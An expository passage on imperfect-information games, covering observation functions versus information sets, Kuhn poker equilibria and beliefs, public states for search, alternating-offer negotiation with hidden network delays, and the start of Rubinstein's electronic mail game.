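# Imperfect information in turn-taking games: observation functions, observed histories and information sets

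## Histories, observation functions and information sets

A game has imperfect information when at least one player must choose without having seen everything that has happened so far. Poker is the standard example, since each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Chess has perfect information because both players see every move. Many real negotiations are more like poker. A buyer does not see the offers that the seller makes to other buyers, and an offer can get lost in a network without its sender noticing.

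Reasoning about a game with imperfect information requires specifying what each player knows at each point. Game theorists mostly do this with information sets, each of which groups courses of play that look the same to a player. The alternative is an observation function, which lists what a player has seen after every possible course of play. Dave de Jonge's *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), an open textbook that he extends every few months, uses observation functions and defines them in the game theory chapter of its August 2026 version.

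### Turn-taking games

In a turn-taking game, one player at a time chooses an action. A history, written h, is the full sequence of actions up to some point, for example (a1, a2, a3). H is the set of all histories the rules allow, including the empty history, before anyone has acted. H must also be closed under prefixes, which means it contains every initial stretch of each of its sequences. If (a1, a2, a3) belongs to H, then so do (a1, a2) and (a1), because play has to pass through them to reach the third action. H can be drawn as a tree, with the empty history at the root and a branch for every choice.

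H determines which actions are legal. An action a is legal after h if ha, the sequence h with a added at the end, is also in H. If no action is legal after h, then h is a terminal history and the game is over.

A turn function P maps each non-terminal history to whoever moves next, which is either one of the players or nature, an imaginary player who makes the random choices, such as dealing the cards. Nature has no aims and no strategy to work out, so the game specifies a known probability for each legal action at every history where nature moves. The game also assigns a numerical payoff u_i(z) to each player i except nature at every terminal history z, and player i wants this payoff to be as large as possible.

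Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling (2021) note in *The Partially Observable History Process* that any game in which all players choose at once can also be put in sequential form, as long as the later players do not see the earlier actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, player 1 can choose first and player 2 second, with player 1's choice hidden from player 2 until the end. So even a game without cards or lost messages may need a way to record who has seen what.

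### The observation function

De Jonge adds an observation function f_i for each player i. It maps every history h to a sequence of signals f_i(h), called the observed history, which is the only information player i has after h. A signal can be anything, such as a card, a price or a sentence from a referee. The one requirement is that if h is a prefix of h', then f_i(h) must be a prefix of f_i(h'). This means that further play can add signals to the end of a player's observed history but cannot change or remove earlier ones.

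The requirement allows an action to add any number of signals, including none. Suppose that h = (a1, a2, a3, a4) and f_i(h) = (o1, o2, o4). Player i received o1 after the first action and o2 after the second. The third action produced no signal, so his observed history after (a1, a2, a3) was still (o1, o2), and he received o4 after the fourth. The subscripts are only for the reader. Player i sees three signals in a row and cannot tell that four actions have occurred unless the content of the signals reveals it.

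Requiring every action to produce a signal, even an empty one such as "something happened", would be tidier but would change the game. *Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2022) gives an example. Ann, who chairs a committee, can end the matter at once, pass it straight to Dave, or consult Bob and Chloe. If Bob and Chloe both vote D, the matter goes to Dave with the same message he would have received from Ann directly, that it is his turn and he can choose L or R. Dave cannot tell which route the matter took, but only because he hears nothing while Bob and Chloe deliberate. If he received even a bare notice that Ann had moved, he would get two messages by the route through Bob and Chloe and one by the direct route, so he could tell them apart by counting messages.

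Some formalisms rule out Dave's situation, although De Jonge's function allows it. In *Observation and Distinction. Representing Information in Infinite Games* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2018), a player receives exactly one symbol per stage and so always knows how many stages have passed. The player can therefore always tell a history of one move from a history of two.

A player's signals normally include his own actions. Battigalli and Generoso explicitly include them in the player's record, as do Kovarik and Lisy (2019) in *Problems with the EFG formalism* (EFG stands for extensive-form game, a game in tree form). The prefix requirement alone does not guarantee that the record includes them, and a player whose record does not change when he moves can lose count of his turns, like the absent-minded driver.

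### Whose turn it is, and what a strategy can depend on

The turn function P depends on the full history, which the players do not have. De Jonge therefore also gives each player i an individual turn rule that takes the observed history instead. It returns the name of the player to move, or "?" if player i cannot tell whose turn it is. Player i must know when it is his own turn, or the game would stall, so the rule may return "?" only when another player is to move. If two histories give player i the same observed history, then he is to move in both or in neither. Kovarik and Lisy impose the same condition on their model.

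Dave needs the "?" because he cannot always tell whose turn it is. Ann moves first. If she consults Bob and Chloe, Bob moves next (we place him before Chloe so that only one player moves at a time). Dave receives nothing in between, so his observed history is the same on Ann's turn and on Bob's. He does know that it is not his own turn, which is enough for the game to run.

A strategy for player i assigns an action to each observed history after which it is his turn. (If he randomises, it assigns probabilities to the actions instead.) If the strategy depended on the full history, it could prescribe one action when an opponent holds an ace and another when the opponent holds a king, which player i could not carry out. *Game Theory 2024* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, imposes the same restriction by defining strategies on full histories and requiring the same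 action after any two histories that look alike to the player. Under this definition, an imperfect-information game is an ordinary game in tree form with some strategies excluded.

De Jonge leaves out two further conditions to keep the definitions simple. One is that a player must know his legal actions. If f_i(h) = f_i(h') and it is player i's turn, then the same actions must be legal after h and after h'. Otherwise he might attempt an illegal action, or learn from the list of legal actions something his signals were supposed to hide. Battigalli and Generoso build the condition in by making the list of legal actions part of each message. They also mention a way around it for blindfold chess, where a player can lose track of the board and try an impossible move. The rules could make every instruction formally legal but have a player lose the game if he gives one that ordinary chess forbids.

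The other condition is that a player must know his own payoffs. If two terminal histories z and z' give player i the same observed history, then u_i(z) and u_i(z') must be equal. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses a version of this condition, called "observable payoffs", for games in which each player receives some feedback afterward about what the others did. It requires that, for any given action of his own, a player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through that feedback. The condition makes little difference to choices in a single play, because a terminal history comes after the last choice. It matters when people play the same game repeatedly and learn from the results.

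### Information sets, and a game with two cards

Two histories at which player i moves are in the same information set exactly when f_i gives them the same observed history. Since every history has exactly one observed history, the information sets partition the histories at which player i moves. The usual textbook definition is equivalent. In the lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), for instance, an information set consists of points in the game tree that a player cannot tell apart given his or her observations.

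A very small game is enough to see all of this at work. Player 1 holds an ace and a king and discards one of them face down. Player 2 sees only that she has made a discard, and has to guess which card it was. If the guess is right, player 1 pays him 1, and if it is wrong he pays her 1. A referee then announces whether he was right. The game has seven histories:

| History h | To move | Player 1 has seen, f_1(h) | Player 2 has seen, f_2(h) | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
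|---|---|---|---|---|
| | player 1 | | | |
| (ace) | player 2 | (ace) | (discard) | |
| (king) | player 2 | (king) | (discard) | |
| (ace, guess ace) | game over | (ace, guess ace, right) | (discard, guess ace, right) | −1, 1 |
| (ace, guess king) | game over | (ace, guess king, wrong) | (discard, guess king, wrong) | 1, −1 |
| (king, guess ace) | game over | (king, guess ace, wrong) | (discard, guess ace, wrong) | 1, −1 |
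| (king, guess king) | game over | (king, guess king, right) | (discard, guess king, right) | −1, 1 |

Player 1 moves only at the empty history, so she has one information set, which contains only that history. Player 2 moves at (ace) and (king). His observed history is the same at both, f_2(ace) = f_2(king) = (discard), so he also has one information set, {(ace), (king)}.

If player 2 could base his guess on the full history, he would have four strategies, because he could guess either card after (ace) and either card after (king). One of them, guessing ace after (ace) and king after (king), would win every time. But his strategy can use only the observed history (discard), so he has just two: always guess ace, or always guess king. Player 1 can beat either one if she knows which he will use. She also has to avoid being predictable, since she would soon lose money if she habitually discarded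 the ace, and she does best to toss a coin. The game is in effect one of simultaneous choice, because player 2 gains nothing by moving second.

The signal "discard" tells player 2 that it is his turn. He already knew that a discard was coming, but without the signal his observed history after (ace) would be the same as before player 1 moved, so he could not tell whether the discard had happened. The referee's announcement at the end is needed to satisfy the condition on payoffs. Without it, (ace, guess ace) and (king, guess ace) would look identical to player 2, although he wins 1 in the first and loses 1 in the second.

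### From information sets back to observations

Many published games specify only information sets. Kovarik and Lisy show how to construct an observation function from these. A referee announces the name of the current information set whenever player i is to move and otherwise says nothing to him, while player i keeps a log of the announcements and his own actions. His observed history then alternates between names of sets and actions. It ends in the name of a set exactly when he is to move, so he always knows whether it is his turn. In the card game, the referee would say something like "set X" where player 2 previously saw "discard", without changing the game in substance. Grouping the histories by these logs gives back the original partition, provided that it has perfect recall, meaning that the player never forgets what he did or knew earlier.

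Morrill and colleagues use the same construction in a procedure for running games on a computer. The programmer supplies either observation functions or partitions. If there are only partitions, the program sends the player his current information set as his observation. Their player keeps only the newest observation, so this version reproduces any partition, with or without perfect recall.

Different observation functions can produce the same information sets, so the original function cannot always be recovered from them. Kovarik and Lisy give an example. A referee draws a card, A or B, and turns it face up. Player 1 has one second to bet a dollar or give up, and then player 2 has one second to do the same. Player 1 wins all bets if the card is A, and player 2 wins them if it is B. Player 2 has two seconds to think, because he can see the card during player 1's turn. If player 2 must instead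 keep his eyes shut until his own turn begins, the information sets stay the same, because they only concern what a player knows when he moves. His observation function changes, because he now sees the card a turn later. This difference can matter for a program that has to compute its move during play, but not for an analysis that assumes unlimited thinking time.

Battigalli and Generoso have a more basic objection to partitions. Two histories may be in the same information set because the rules hide the difference from the player or because he once knew it and has forgotten, and the partition is the same in both cases. They argue that the rules of a game should not depend on the personal traits of its players, so they describe the flow of messages first and then add each player's memory separately. In a friendly chess game without a written record, both players see every move but have to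 remember the earlier ones, whereas on an online platform the log of moves stays on the screen. The rules about who learns what differ, but for players with perfect memory they lead to the same information sets.

Berwanger and Doyen prove that in their setting, with perfect recall and one symbol per stage, every partition of histories can be produced by an observation function, and every observation function produces such a partition. This equivalence fails when both must be described by finite-state machines, a natural requirement for games that never end. A finite-state machine that outputs observations has a fixed alphabet, which limits how much information it can pass on each round. A finite-state machine that decides whether the player can tell two histories apart does not have that limit, and can describe partitions that no finite-state observation machine can produce.

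### Perfect, imperfect and incomplete information

Perfect information is the special case in which every player observes the full history, so every information set has a single member. Information is imperfect if any information set has two or more members, as player 2's does in the card game.

Incomplete information, unlike imperfect information, means not knowing part of the game itself before it starts, most often the other side's payoffs. In the interview *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, the control theorist Tamer Başar defines a game of complete information as one whose description is common to all players, including their objectives and any probabilities involved. Two poker players who know the deck, the rules and the stakes have complete but imperfect information. A chess player who sees every move but cannot tell whether the opponent would be content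 with a draw has perfect but incomplete information, because the opponent's payoffs are unknown. The two terms are easy to confuse, and the Amsterdam slides at one point have "incomplete-information games" where the subject is plainly imperfect information. A standard construction adds to the confusion by turning incomplete information into imperfect information. It treats an unknown payoff as a hidden move of nature, as in haggling with a buyer whose value the seller does not know.

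### Where the two descriptions come from

Information sets date from the beginning of the general theory of games, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used partitions to describe players' information in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Harold Kuhn gave the description its usual form in 1953. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2021) describes his version as starting with the tree and then adding information as a partition of the points at which players move. Observation functions have a more scattered history, much of it in computer science. Berwanger and Doyen trace them to work by John Reif and others on finite-state systems that a player can observe only in part. Morrill and colleagues take theirs from the partially observable Markov decision process, a model that Smallwood and Sondik published in 1973, in which a single decision maker receives signals about a changing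 environment without seeing its state. Kovarik and Lisy set out to add observations to Kuhn's trees, but they now recommend replacing the trees with the partially observable stochastic game, a model that includes observations from the beginning.

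## Kuhn poker: hidden cards and visible bets

Real poker has far too many histories to list. In 1950 Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut it down to three cards and a single bet. That left a game he could solve completely, and one that still has bluffing in it. (This is the same Harold Kuhn who gave information sets their usual form three years later.)

The cards are a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of 1 and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then bets 1 or checks, which means passing without a bet. If she bets, player 2 can fold and lose his ante, or call by matching her bet. If she checks, player 2 can check as well or bet 1, and if he bets, she has to fold or call. Unless someone folds, both players show their cards and the higher card wins. The winner gains 1 if nobody bet and 2 if a player called a bet.

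### What each player sees

Nature moves first and picks one of six deals, each with probability 1/6. In the deal JQ, player 1 gets the jack and player 2 gets the queen, so f_1(JQ) = (J) and f_2(JQ) = (Q). After the deal, both players see every action. The table gives the two observation functions in full, with x for player 1's card and y for player 2's.

| History h | To move | f_1(h) | f_2(h) | Payoff to player 1 |
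|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | nature | empty | empty | |
| (xy) | player 1 | (x) | (y) | |
| (xy, check) | player 2 | (x, check) | (y, check) | |
| (xy, bet) | player 2 | (x, bet) | (y, bet) | |
| (xy, check, bet) | player 1 | (x, check, bet) | (y, check, bet) | |
| (xy, check, check) | game over | (x, check, check, y) | (y, check, check, x) | 1 if x is higher, −1 if y is |
| (xy, check, bet, fold) | game over | (x, check, bet, fold) | (y, check, bet, fold) | −1 |
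| (xy, check, bet, call) | game over | (x, check, bet, call, y) | (y, check, bet, call, x) | 2 if x is higher, −2 if y is |
| (xy, bet, fold) | game over | (x, bet, fold) | (y, bet, fold) | 1 |
| (xy, bet, call) | game over | (x, bet, call, y) | (y, bet, call, x) | 2 if x is higher, −2 if y is |

When the players show their cards, each observes the other's card as a final signal, so both know their payoffs. After a fold, the cards stay hidden, but the payoffs don't depend on them.

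Each of the six deals has four points where a player must choose, so there are 24 decision histories. The betting can end in five ways, which makes 30 terminal histories. Each player sees only her own card, and her opponent could have either of the other two, so the decision histories fall into 12 information sets of two histories each, six sets per player. For example, player 2's observed history (Q, bet) corresponds to the information set {(JQ, bet), (KQ, bet)}.

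Player 2 has two actions at each of his six information sets, so he has 2^6 = 64 strategies that do not involve chance. If he could see the full history, he would have 12 decisions and 2^12 = 4,096 such strategies. Kuhn counts only 27 strategies for player 1 because he leaves out instructions for turns that her own earlier choice rules out. She then has three plans for each of the three cards: bet, check and then fold, or check and then call.

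### The equilibria

Many of these strategies are plainly bad. A player should never call with the jack, which always loses a showdown, or fold the king, which always wins one. Player 1 also should not open by betting with the queen, since player 2 would fold the jack and call with the king. For the same reason, player 2 should check with the queen after player 1 checks.

Five choices remain open, and Kuhn found every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of probabilities for these choices at which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, he bluffs by betting the jack with probability 1/3, and when he faces a bet with the queen, he calls with probability 1/3. He always bets or calls with the king. Player 1 has many equilibrium strategies, one for each value of a between 0 and 1/3. She bets the jack with probability a and the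 king with probability 3a. If she checks the queen and player 2 bets, she calls with probability a + 1/3. She loses 1/18 per hand on average for every value of a. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of programs that learn to exploit weak poker play, uses a = 1/3 for its reference opponent.

Player 2's calling rate makes player 1 willing to bluff only some of the time. If she checks the jack, she always loses 1. If she bets it against the king, she loses 2. If she bets it against the queen, player 2 calls a third of the time and she loses 2; otherwise she wins 1, for an average of 0. Player 2 is equally likely to hold either card, so betting also loses 1 on average.

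Kuhn attributed player 1's disadvantage to having to take the initiative. Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, attribute it to her having less information, since she has seen only her card when she first acts, while player 2 has also seen her action when he makes his first choice.

### Working out a belief

Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. His information set contains (JQ, bet) and (KQ, bet), and his belief is the probability he gives to each. Bayes' rule supplies it. He multiplies the probability of each deal by the probability that player 1 would bet on it, then divides by the total:

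P(jack | Q, bet) = (1/6 × a) / (1/6 × a + 1/6 × 3a) = a / 4a = 1/4

A call wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so on average it gives 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1. Folding also gives −1, so he is indifferent between the two, as he must be if he calls only some of the time.

The figure of 1/4 comes from the stakes. The lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* solve another three-card game with the same stakes, in which player 1 must either bet or fold. A player 2 with the middle card again believes with probability 1/4 that the bet is a bluff.

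The belief depends on player 1's strategy as well as on the signal. If she bet the jack as often as the king, the probability of a jack would be 1/2, a call would average 0, and player 2 should always call. Loriente and Diez study a smaller mistake. They start from the solution with a = 1/3 and raise player 1's probabilities of bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen by σ each. Even if σ is tiny, player 2's best reply switches to always calling with the queen and never bluffing, and his average gain rises from 1/18 to 1/18 + σ/2.

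A check can also give player 2 information. If he holds the jack and sees a check, the probability that player 1 has the queen is 1/(2 − 3a). When a = 0, she checks with every card, so he learns nothing and the probability is 1/2. When a = 1/3, she always bets the king, so the probability is 1.

At a = 0, the formula for (Q, bet) gives 0/0, because player 1 never opens with a bet and this observed history never occurs. Player 2's strategy still needs an entry there, because his likely response keeps player 1 from betting. He has to call exactly a third of the time, since she would do better to bet the king if he called more often and to bluff with the jack if he called less. Calling at that rate is only sensible if he believes that the probability of a jack is 1/4. Loriente and Diez therefore list 1/4 for this case too, although Bayes' rule no longer produces it. When he holds the jack or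 the king, any belief will do, since he folds the jack and calls with the king regardless. Beliefs after moves that should not occur matter much more in haggling over a price.

Loriente and Diez criticize Kuhn for leaving beliefs out of his solution, but by their own calculations all of his equilibria are compatible with suitable beliefs, so the omission did no harm in this game.

### Changing what player 2 sees

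Suppose player 2 also sees the undealt card. After the deal JQ, his first signals are Q for his own card and K for the undealt one, so he can infer that player 1 has the jack. His six information sets of two histories each become twelve sets of one history each. Player 1's sets don't change, so the game still has imperfect information, but only for her.

This one extra signal doubles player 1's average loss, from 1/18 per hand in the original game to 1/9. She wins 1 with the king, because player 2 folds or checks, and loses 1 with the jack. With the queen, her best choice is to check. Player 2 then always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. She calls two-thirds of his bets and loses 1/3 on average. Her average over the three cards is therefore (1 − 1 − 1/3)/3 = −1/9.

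Suppose instead that player 2 sees his card but cannot tell a check from a bet. After either action, his signal is just "player 1 has moved". If he holds the queen, (JQ, check), (KQ, check), (JQ, bet) and (KQ, bet) would all belong to one information set. But he can check or bet after a check, and fold or call after a bet. This violates the condition that the legal actions be the same at every history in an information set, which *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) also imposes, so these rules do not define a game.

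Kuhn's own labels avoid the problem. He uses only two actions, "bet" and "pass", where passing after a bet means folding and betting after a bet means calling. So player 2 has the same two actions at all four histories. The game is well defined, though it is odd that player 2 must decide whether to put in another unit without knowing whether player 1 has done so.

### What information sets leave out

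Textbooks usually draw Kuhn poker as a tree with dashed lines between the histories in each information set. The drawing contains everything needed to find the equilibria, but it omits what a player knows when it is not his turn, as in the betting game that player 2 could play with his eyes open or shut. For example, if player 2 in Kuhn poker had to leave his card face down until player 1 had acted, f_2(JQ) would be empty, but the twelve information sets would be the same.

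The drawing also doesn't show which signals are public. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) explains public signals through common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A signal is public if everyone gets it in a way that makes it obvious that everyone did, as when someone speaks to the group or puts a card face up on the table.

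Two people who know the same thing may still be unable to coordinate. For example, a traveller may know that a friend would be happy to pick him up from the airport, and the friend may know that he would like that. He should probably still take a taxi unless they have talked about it.

### Private and public observations

Kovařík and colleagues propose a model called the factored-observation stochastic game, which keeps track of both matters. It has a set of players and a set of world states, one of which is the starting state. For each state, the rules specify which players are active and what they may do. When the active players simultaneously take joint action a in state w, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state w', and each player i receives a reward R_i(w, a).

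The observation function takes the step (w, a, w') and returns a private observation O_priv(i) for each player and one public observation O_pub. Player i receives both and can tell which is public. His information state is the sequence of his observations and actions so far, which corresponds to the observed history in de Jonge's model. The public state is the sequence of public observations alone.

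Players receive rewards during play but don't necessarily see them, just as a thief can take a wallet without looking inside. Every player receives an observation at every step, even if it is empty, so players can always count the steps. The model therefore excludes situations like Dave's on the committee, and whether a game tree fits it depends on the timing of moves.

In Kuhn poker, the deal gives each player his or her card as a private observation, and every check, bet, call or fold is a public one. Kovařík and colleagues draw the game as separate trees for the full game, for player 1's view and for the public view. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, picks out one moment from this drawing, when player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack and player 1 has just bet:

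| View | Record so far | Deals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full game | queen, jack, bet | QJ |
| Player 1 | queen, bet | QJ, QK |
| Player 2 | jack, bet | QJ, KJ |
| Public | bet | all six |

The last row is the public state. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes it as the information set of an outside observer who receives no private signals. A public state always consists of whole information sets. This one contains six histories, which make up three information sets of player 2, one for each card he might hold.

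Splitting the observations does not affect how anyone should play. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if the two parts are merged again, the players have the same information, choices and outcomes as before. The split helps people who write programs that need to break the game into smaller parts.

### Public states in Texas hold'em

In 2014, Neil Burch and others proposed a method for working out public states afterwards from the information sets. It groups histories, even outside a player's turn, by the same kind of log of information sets and own actions that Kovarik and Lisy's referee produces. In effect, the player learns nothing between his own action and his next turn. In Kuhn poker, this would mean that player 2 does not know his own card while player 1 makes her first choice.

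Kovarik and Lisy tried the method on limit Texas hold'em, where each player gets two private cards and five public cards arrive over four rounds of betting. They considered a game in which both players make only the standard bets and nobody folds or raises. Someone watching the table would count 12 public states, but the method gives five, and these do not match the betting rounds. In a footnote to the later paper by Kovařík and colleagues, one author admits that his or her algorithms and informal ideas had relied on the intuitive public states while the formal analysis used the ones the method gives.

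A cleverer method would not fully solve the problem, because the partition does not contain the missing information. Kovařík and colleagues show two games that have the same tree and the same information sets for the players who move, but different public states. Someone has to supply the missing information from the rules of the game.

### Why search programs need public states

A chess program can look ahead from the current position and ignore the rest of the game, but a poker program cannot look ahead from its own cards alone. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, he needs to know how often player 1 bets with the jack. That depends on how she expects him to respond, and as far as she knows, he might have the king. So he has to work out what he would do with the king, even though he knows he does not have it. Continuing this reasoning brings in all six deals, but no history in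 which player 1 checked, because both players saw the bet. A program can therefore examine the public state separately from the rest of the game.

Common knowledge can sometimes narrow the possible deals further than the public state does. Schmid gives the example of a game with only four possible deals: both players get an ace, both get a king, both get a queen, or player 1 gets a king and player 2 an ace. If both have queens, each can infer the other's card, and it is common knowledge that no other deal is possible. The players have received no public signal of this, so the public state still contains all four deals. Finding the smaller set takes a chain of reasoning about what each player thinks possible, while the public state can be read directly from the public record. In ordinary poker the two sets are the same, so nothing is lost by using the public state.

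The program also needs probabilities, since the right response to a bet depends on how often player 1 bluffs. A public belief state combines the public state with a list for each player, giving the probability of each information state that player might be in. Schmid notes that in hold'em the two lists together are more than a hundred times shorter than a list of every combination of hands. The value of a public belief state is also a list, with one number for each hand a player might have, whereas a chess program uses a single number for the value of a position.

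*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the public belief state is the right input for a value network, a neural network that estimates how well each player will do from a given point. The argument covers two-player games in which actions are public and one player's gain is the other's loss. With this input, a program can look only a few moves ahead and use the network's estimates instead of searching further, much as chess and Go programs do.

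Poker programs used this kind of search before the factored model existed. DeepStack, which Schmid helped to build, used it to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em. Its designers could take the public states directly from the rules of poker, where everyone sees the bets and the shared cards. Kovařík and colleagues object that such game-specific solutions are hard to carry over to other games. The two 2026 papers on search, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* and *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, both start from the factored model. A public state is only useful if it narrows down the possibilities, and in Fog of War chess the players share so little public information that search needs a different approach.

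## Offers sent over a network: unseen delays and lost messages

In Kuhn poker, players can't see each other's cards, but they both see every bet as it happens. A program negotiating over a network has a record of when it sent an offer, but it can't observe when the offer arrived or, in the worst case, whether it arrived at all.

### The alternating offers protocol

De Jonge models such a negotiation with the alternating offers protocol, in which two players take turns making proposals. Player 1 makes the first proposal, and whoever receives a proposal either accepts it or replies with a new one. If an acceptance arrives by the deadline T, there is a deal. Otherwise, each player gets its reservation value, which is what it has without a deal. Both players know what every possible deal is worth to each of them, which people haggling over a price usually do not.

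An action has four parts: who acts, whether the message is a proposal or an acceptance, the offer it concerns, and the time of sending. For example, (1, propose, x, 1.0) means that player 1 proposes deal x at time 1.0. Nature then draws a delay d from a known distribution, and a message sent at time t arrives at t + d. The sender sees t, and the receiver sees t + d. A player that wants to think for two seconds chooses a sending time two seconds later, so waiting is not a separate move.

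De Jonge's formula for the observation function contains a slip. It gives the receiver a signal with the arrival time t + d as soon as the sender has acted, but at that history nature has not yet drawn d. (The list of changes for the November 2026 version mentions only a new chapter, so the slip is probably still there.) The remedy is to let the receiver observe nothing until nature has moved. When player i sends a message to player j, the observed histories then grow as follows, with c standing for "propose" or "accept":

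| Action | Added to f_i | Added to f_j | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| player i sends (i, c, x, t) | (i, c, x, t) | nothing | nature |
| nature draws d | nothing | (i, c, x, t + d) | player j, unless the game is over |

The last column gives the turn function P. A player has to work out from its observed history whether it is its turn to move. If the last signal is an incoming proposal, the player moves next. If the last signal is the player's own message, its individual turn rule returns "?", because nature may still have to draw the delay or the other player may already be choosing a reply. For an empty observed history, player 1's rule returns "player 1", because player 1 knows that it opens the game. Player 2's rule returns "?" for an empty observed history, because player 2 can't tell whether player 1's first proposal is on its way.

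### A deal that fails by a tenth of a second

Suppose the deadline is 10. Player 1 proposes x, player 2 counters with y, and player 1 thinks about y for a long time before accepting it.

| Action | Player 1 observes | Player 2 observes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, propose, x, 1.0) | (1, propose, x, 1.0) | |
| delay 0.2 | | (1, propose, x, 1.2) |
| (2, propose, y, 3.0) | | (2, propose, y, 3.0) |
| delay 0.4 | (2, propose, y, 3.4) | |
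| (1, accept, y, 9.8) | (1, accept, y, 9.8) | |
| delay 0.3 | | (1, accept, y, 10.1) |

Reading down the columns gives the two observed histories at the end:

f_1(h) = ((1, propose, x, 1.0), (2, propose, y, 3.4), (1, accept, y, 9.8))

f_2(h) = ((1, propose, x, 1.2), (2, propose, y, 3.0), (1, accept, y, 10.1))

The two players' observed histories contain the same three messages, but the time of each message differs between them. The acceptance was sent before the deadline but arrived after it, so there is no deal.

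When player 1 decides to accept at 9.8, it has observed only the first two signals. It knows that 2.4 seconds passed between sending x and receiving y. It doesn't know how much of that was the first delay, how much was player 2 thinking, and how much was the second delay. Its information set contains every history in which the three add up to 2.4, for example:

| First delay | Player 2's thinking time | Second delay | |
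|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | what actually happened |
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | instant network, slow opponent |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | slow network, instant opponent |

In Kuhn poker each information set had two histories. This one has infinitely many, unless the rules round times to, say, the nearest millisecond.

Whether player 1 should accept so late depends on the delay to come. If delays are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.5, an acceptance sent at 9.8 arrives in time with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%, while one sent by 9.5 always arrives in time. Seeing the two earlier delays would help player 1 predict the next one only if nature did not draw each delay independently, for example if long delays early on made a long delay later more likely.

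The run also breaks the condition that players must know their own payoffs, one of those that De Jonge leaves out of his definitions. Player 1's observed history ends with (1, accept, y, 9.8) whether the last delay was 0.1, which makes a deal, or 0.3, which doesn't. A referee who announces the result to both players at the end would fix this, but real networks rarely have one.

### An equilibrium for almost every deal

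De Jonge defines the game with hidden delays but analyses it as if both players saw them. This simplifies it to a game of perfect information, so strategies can depend on the full history and neither player needs beliefs about the delays.

A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The main result is that if the deadline is late enough, every Pareto-optimal deal that both players prefer to no deal is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

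To see why, pick such a deal x and suppose both players use the same strategy. Each player proposes x whenever it makes an offer, immediately accepts any offer at least as good for itself as x, and rejects all others. Player 1 therefore opens with x, and player 2 accepts.

Player 1 can do better with a different strategy only if it gets a deal z that it prefers to x. Player 2 never proposes z, so player 1 would have to, and player 2 accepts z only if it is at least as good for player 2 as x. But then z would be better for player 1 and no worse for player 2, which is impossible if x is Pareto-optimal. At best, player 1 gets a deal as good for it as x by deviating, and it may end up with no deal, which is worse. The same argument applies to player 2. The deadline only has to leave enough time for one proposal and one acceptance to arrive.

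This argument does not depend on the delays. The stubborn strategy depends only on which offer arrived, so a player can follow it without seeing any delay, and the limit on what a deviation can gain holds however long the messages take. A deadline of 2D makes the deal certain if no delay exceeds D, but no deadline does so if delays have no upper limit. In that case, the strategies still form an equilibrium as long as the delays are independent draws from one distribution, since answering at once gives the best chance of finishing in time, and the probability of a deal approaches 1 as the deadline gets later. The theorem therefore holds with hidden delays, though "outcome" must mean "almost certain outcome" when delays have no upper limit.

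The theorem also gives no reason to expect one split over another. Suppose the players have to divide ten hours of computing time and get nothing without a deal. Then nine hours to one, one hour to nine, and every split in between are equilibrium outcomes.

Some of these equilibria also rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out. In the nine-to-one equilibrium, player 1 turns down an offer of five hours even when the deadline is so close that refusing means getting nothing. Nash equilibrium allows this because the offer never comes. A stricter standard, subgame perfection, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every self-contained remainder of the game. If the delays are visible, a subgame begins at every history that is not terminal, but if they are hidden, information sets generally link a continuation to others that began with a different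 delay, so there are hardly any subgames to check. Ruling out empty threats then requires beliefs about the delays, the complication that the simplification avoided.

### When the message may never arrive

A lost message is like one delayed until after the game ends. In De Jonge's model, that only means there is no deal, because the payoffs follow automatically from the messages that arrived in time. But suppose player 1 has to do something costly to carry out the deal, such as shipping the goods, and has heard nothing since it accepted. It would want a confirmation before shipping. Player 2 might then want to know that its confirmation arrived before preparing the warehouse.

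Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, examined where such confirmations lead. Two players each choose A or B. There are two possible states of the world, a and b. A is the right choice for both in state a, and B is right for both in state b. Choosing B alone is always costly:

| Choices | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
|---|---|---|
| both choose A | M each | 0 each |
| both choose B | 0 each | M each |
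| one chooses A, the other B | 0 for A, −L for B | 0 for A, −L for B |

The loss L is larger than the gain M, which is positive. State b has probability p, which is less than 1/2. Only player 1 learns the state.

In state a, no one sends anything. In state b, player 1's computer automatically sends player 2 a message that the state is b. If it arrives, player 2's computer sends a confirmation, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability e, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player then sees only how many messages his or her own computer sent, and chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice.

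| What happened | Probability | Player 1's count | Player 2's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| state a, no messages | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| state b, first message lost | pe | 1 | 0 |
| state b, second message lost | p(1 − e)e | 1 | 1 |
| state b, third message lost | p(1 − e)²e | 2 | 1 |
| state b, fourth message lost | p(1 − e)³e | 2 | 2 |
| and so on | | | |

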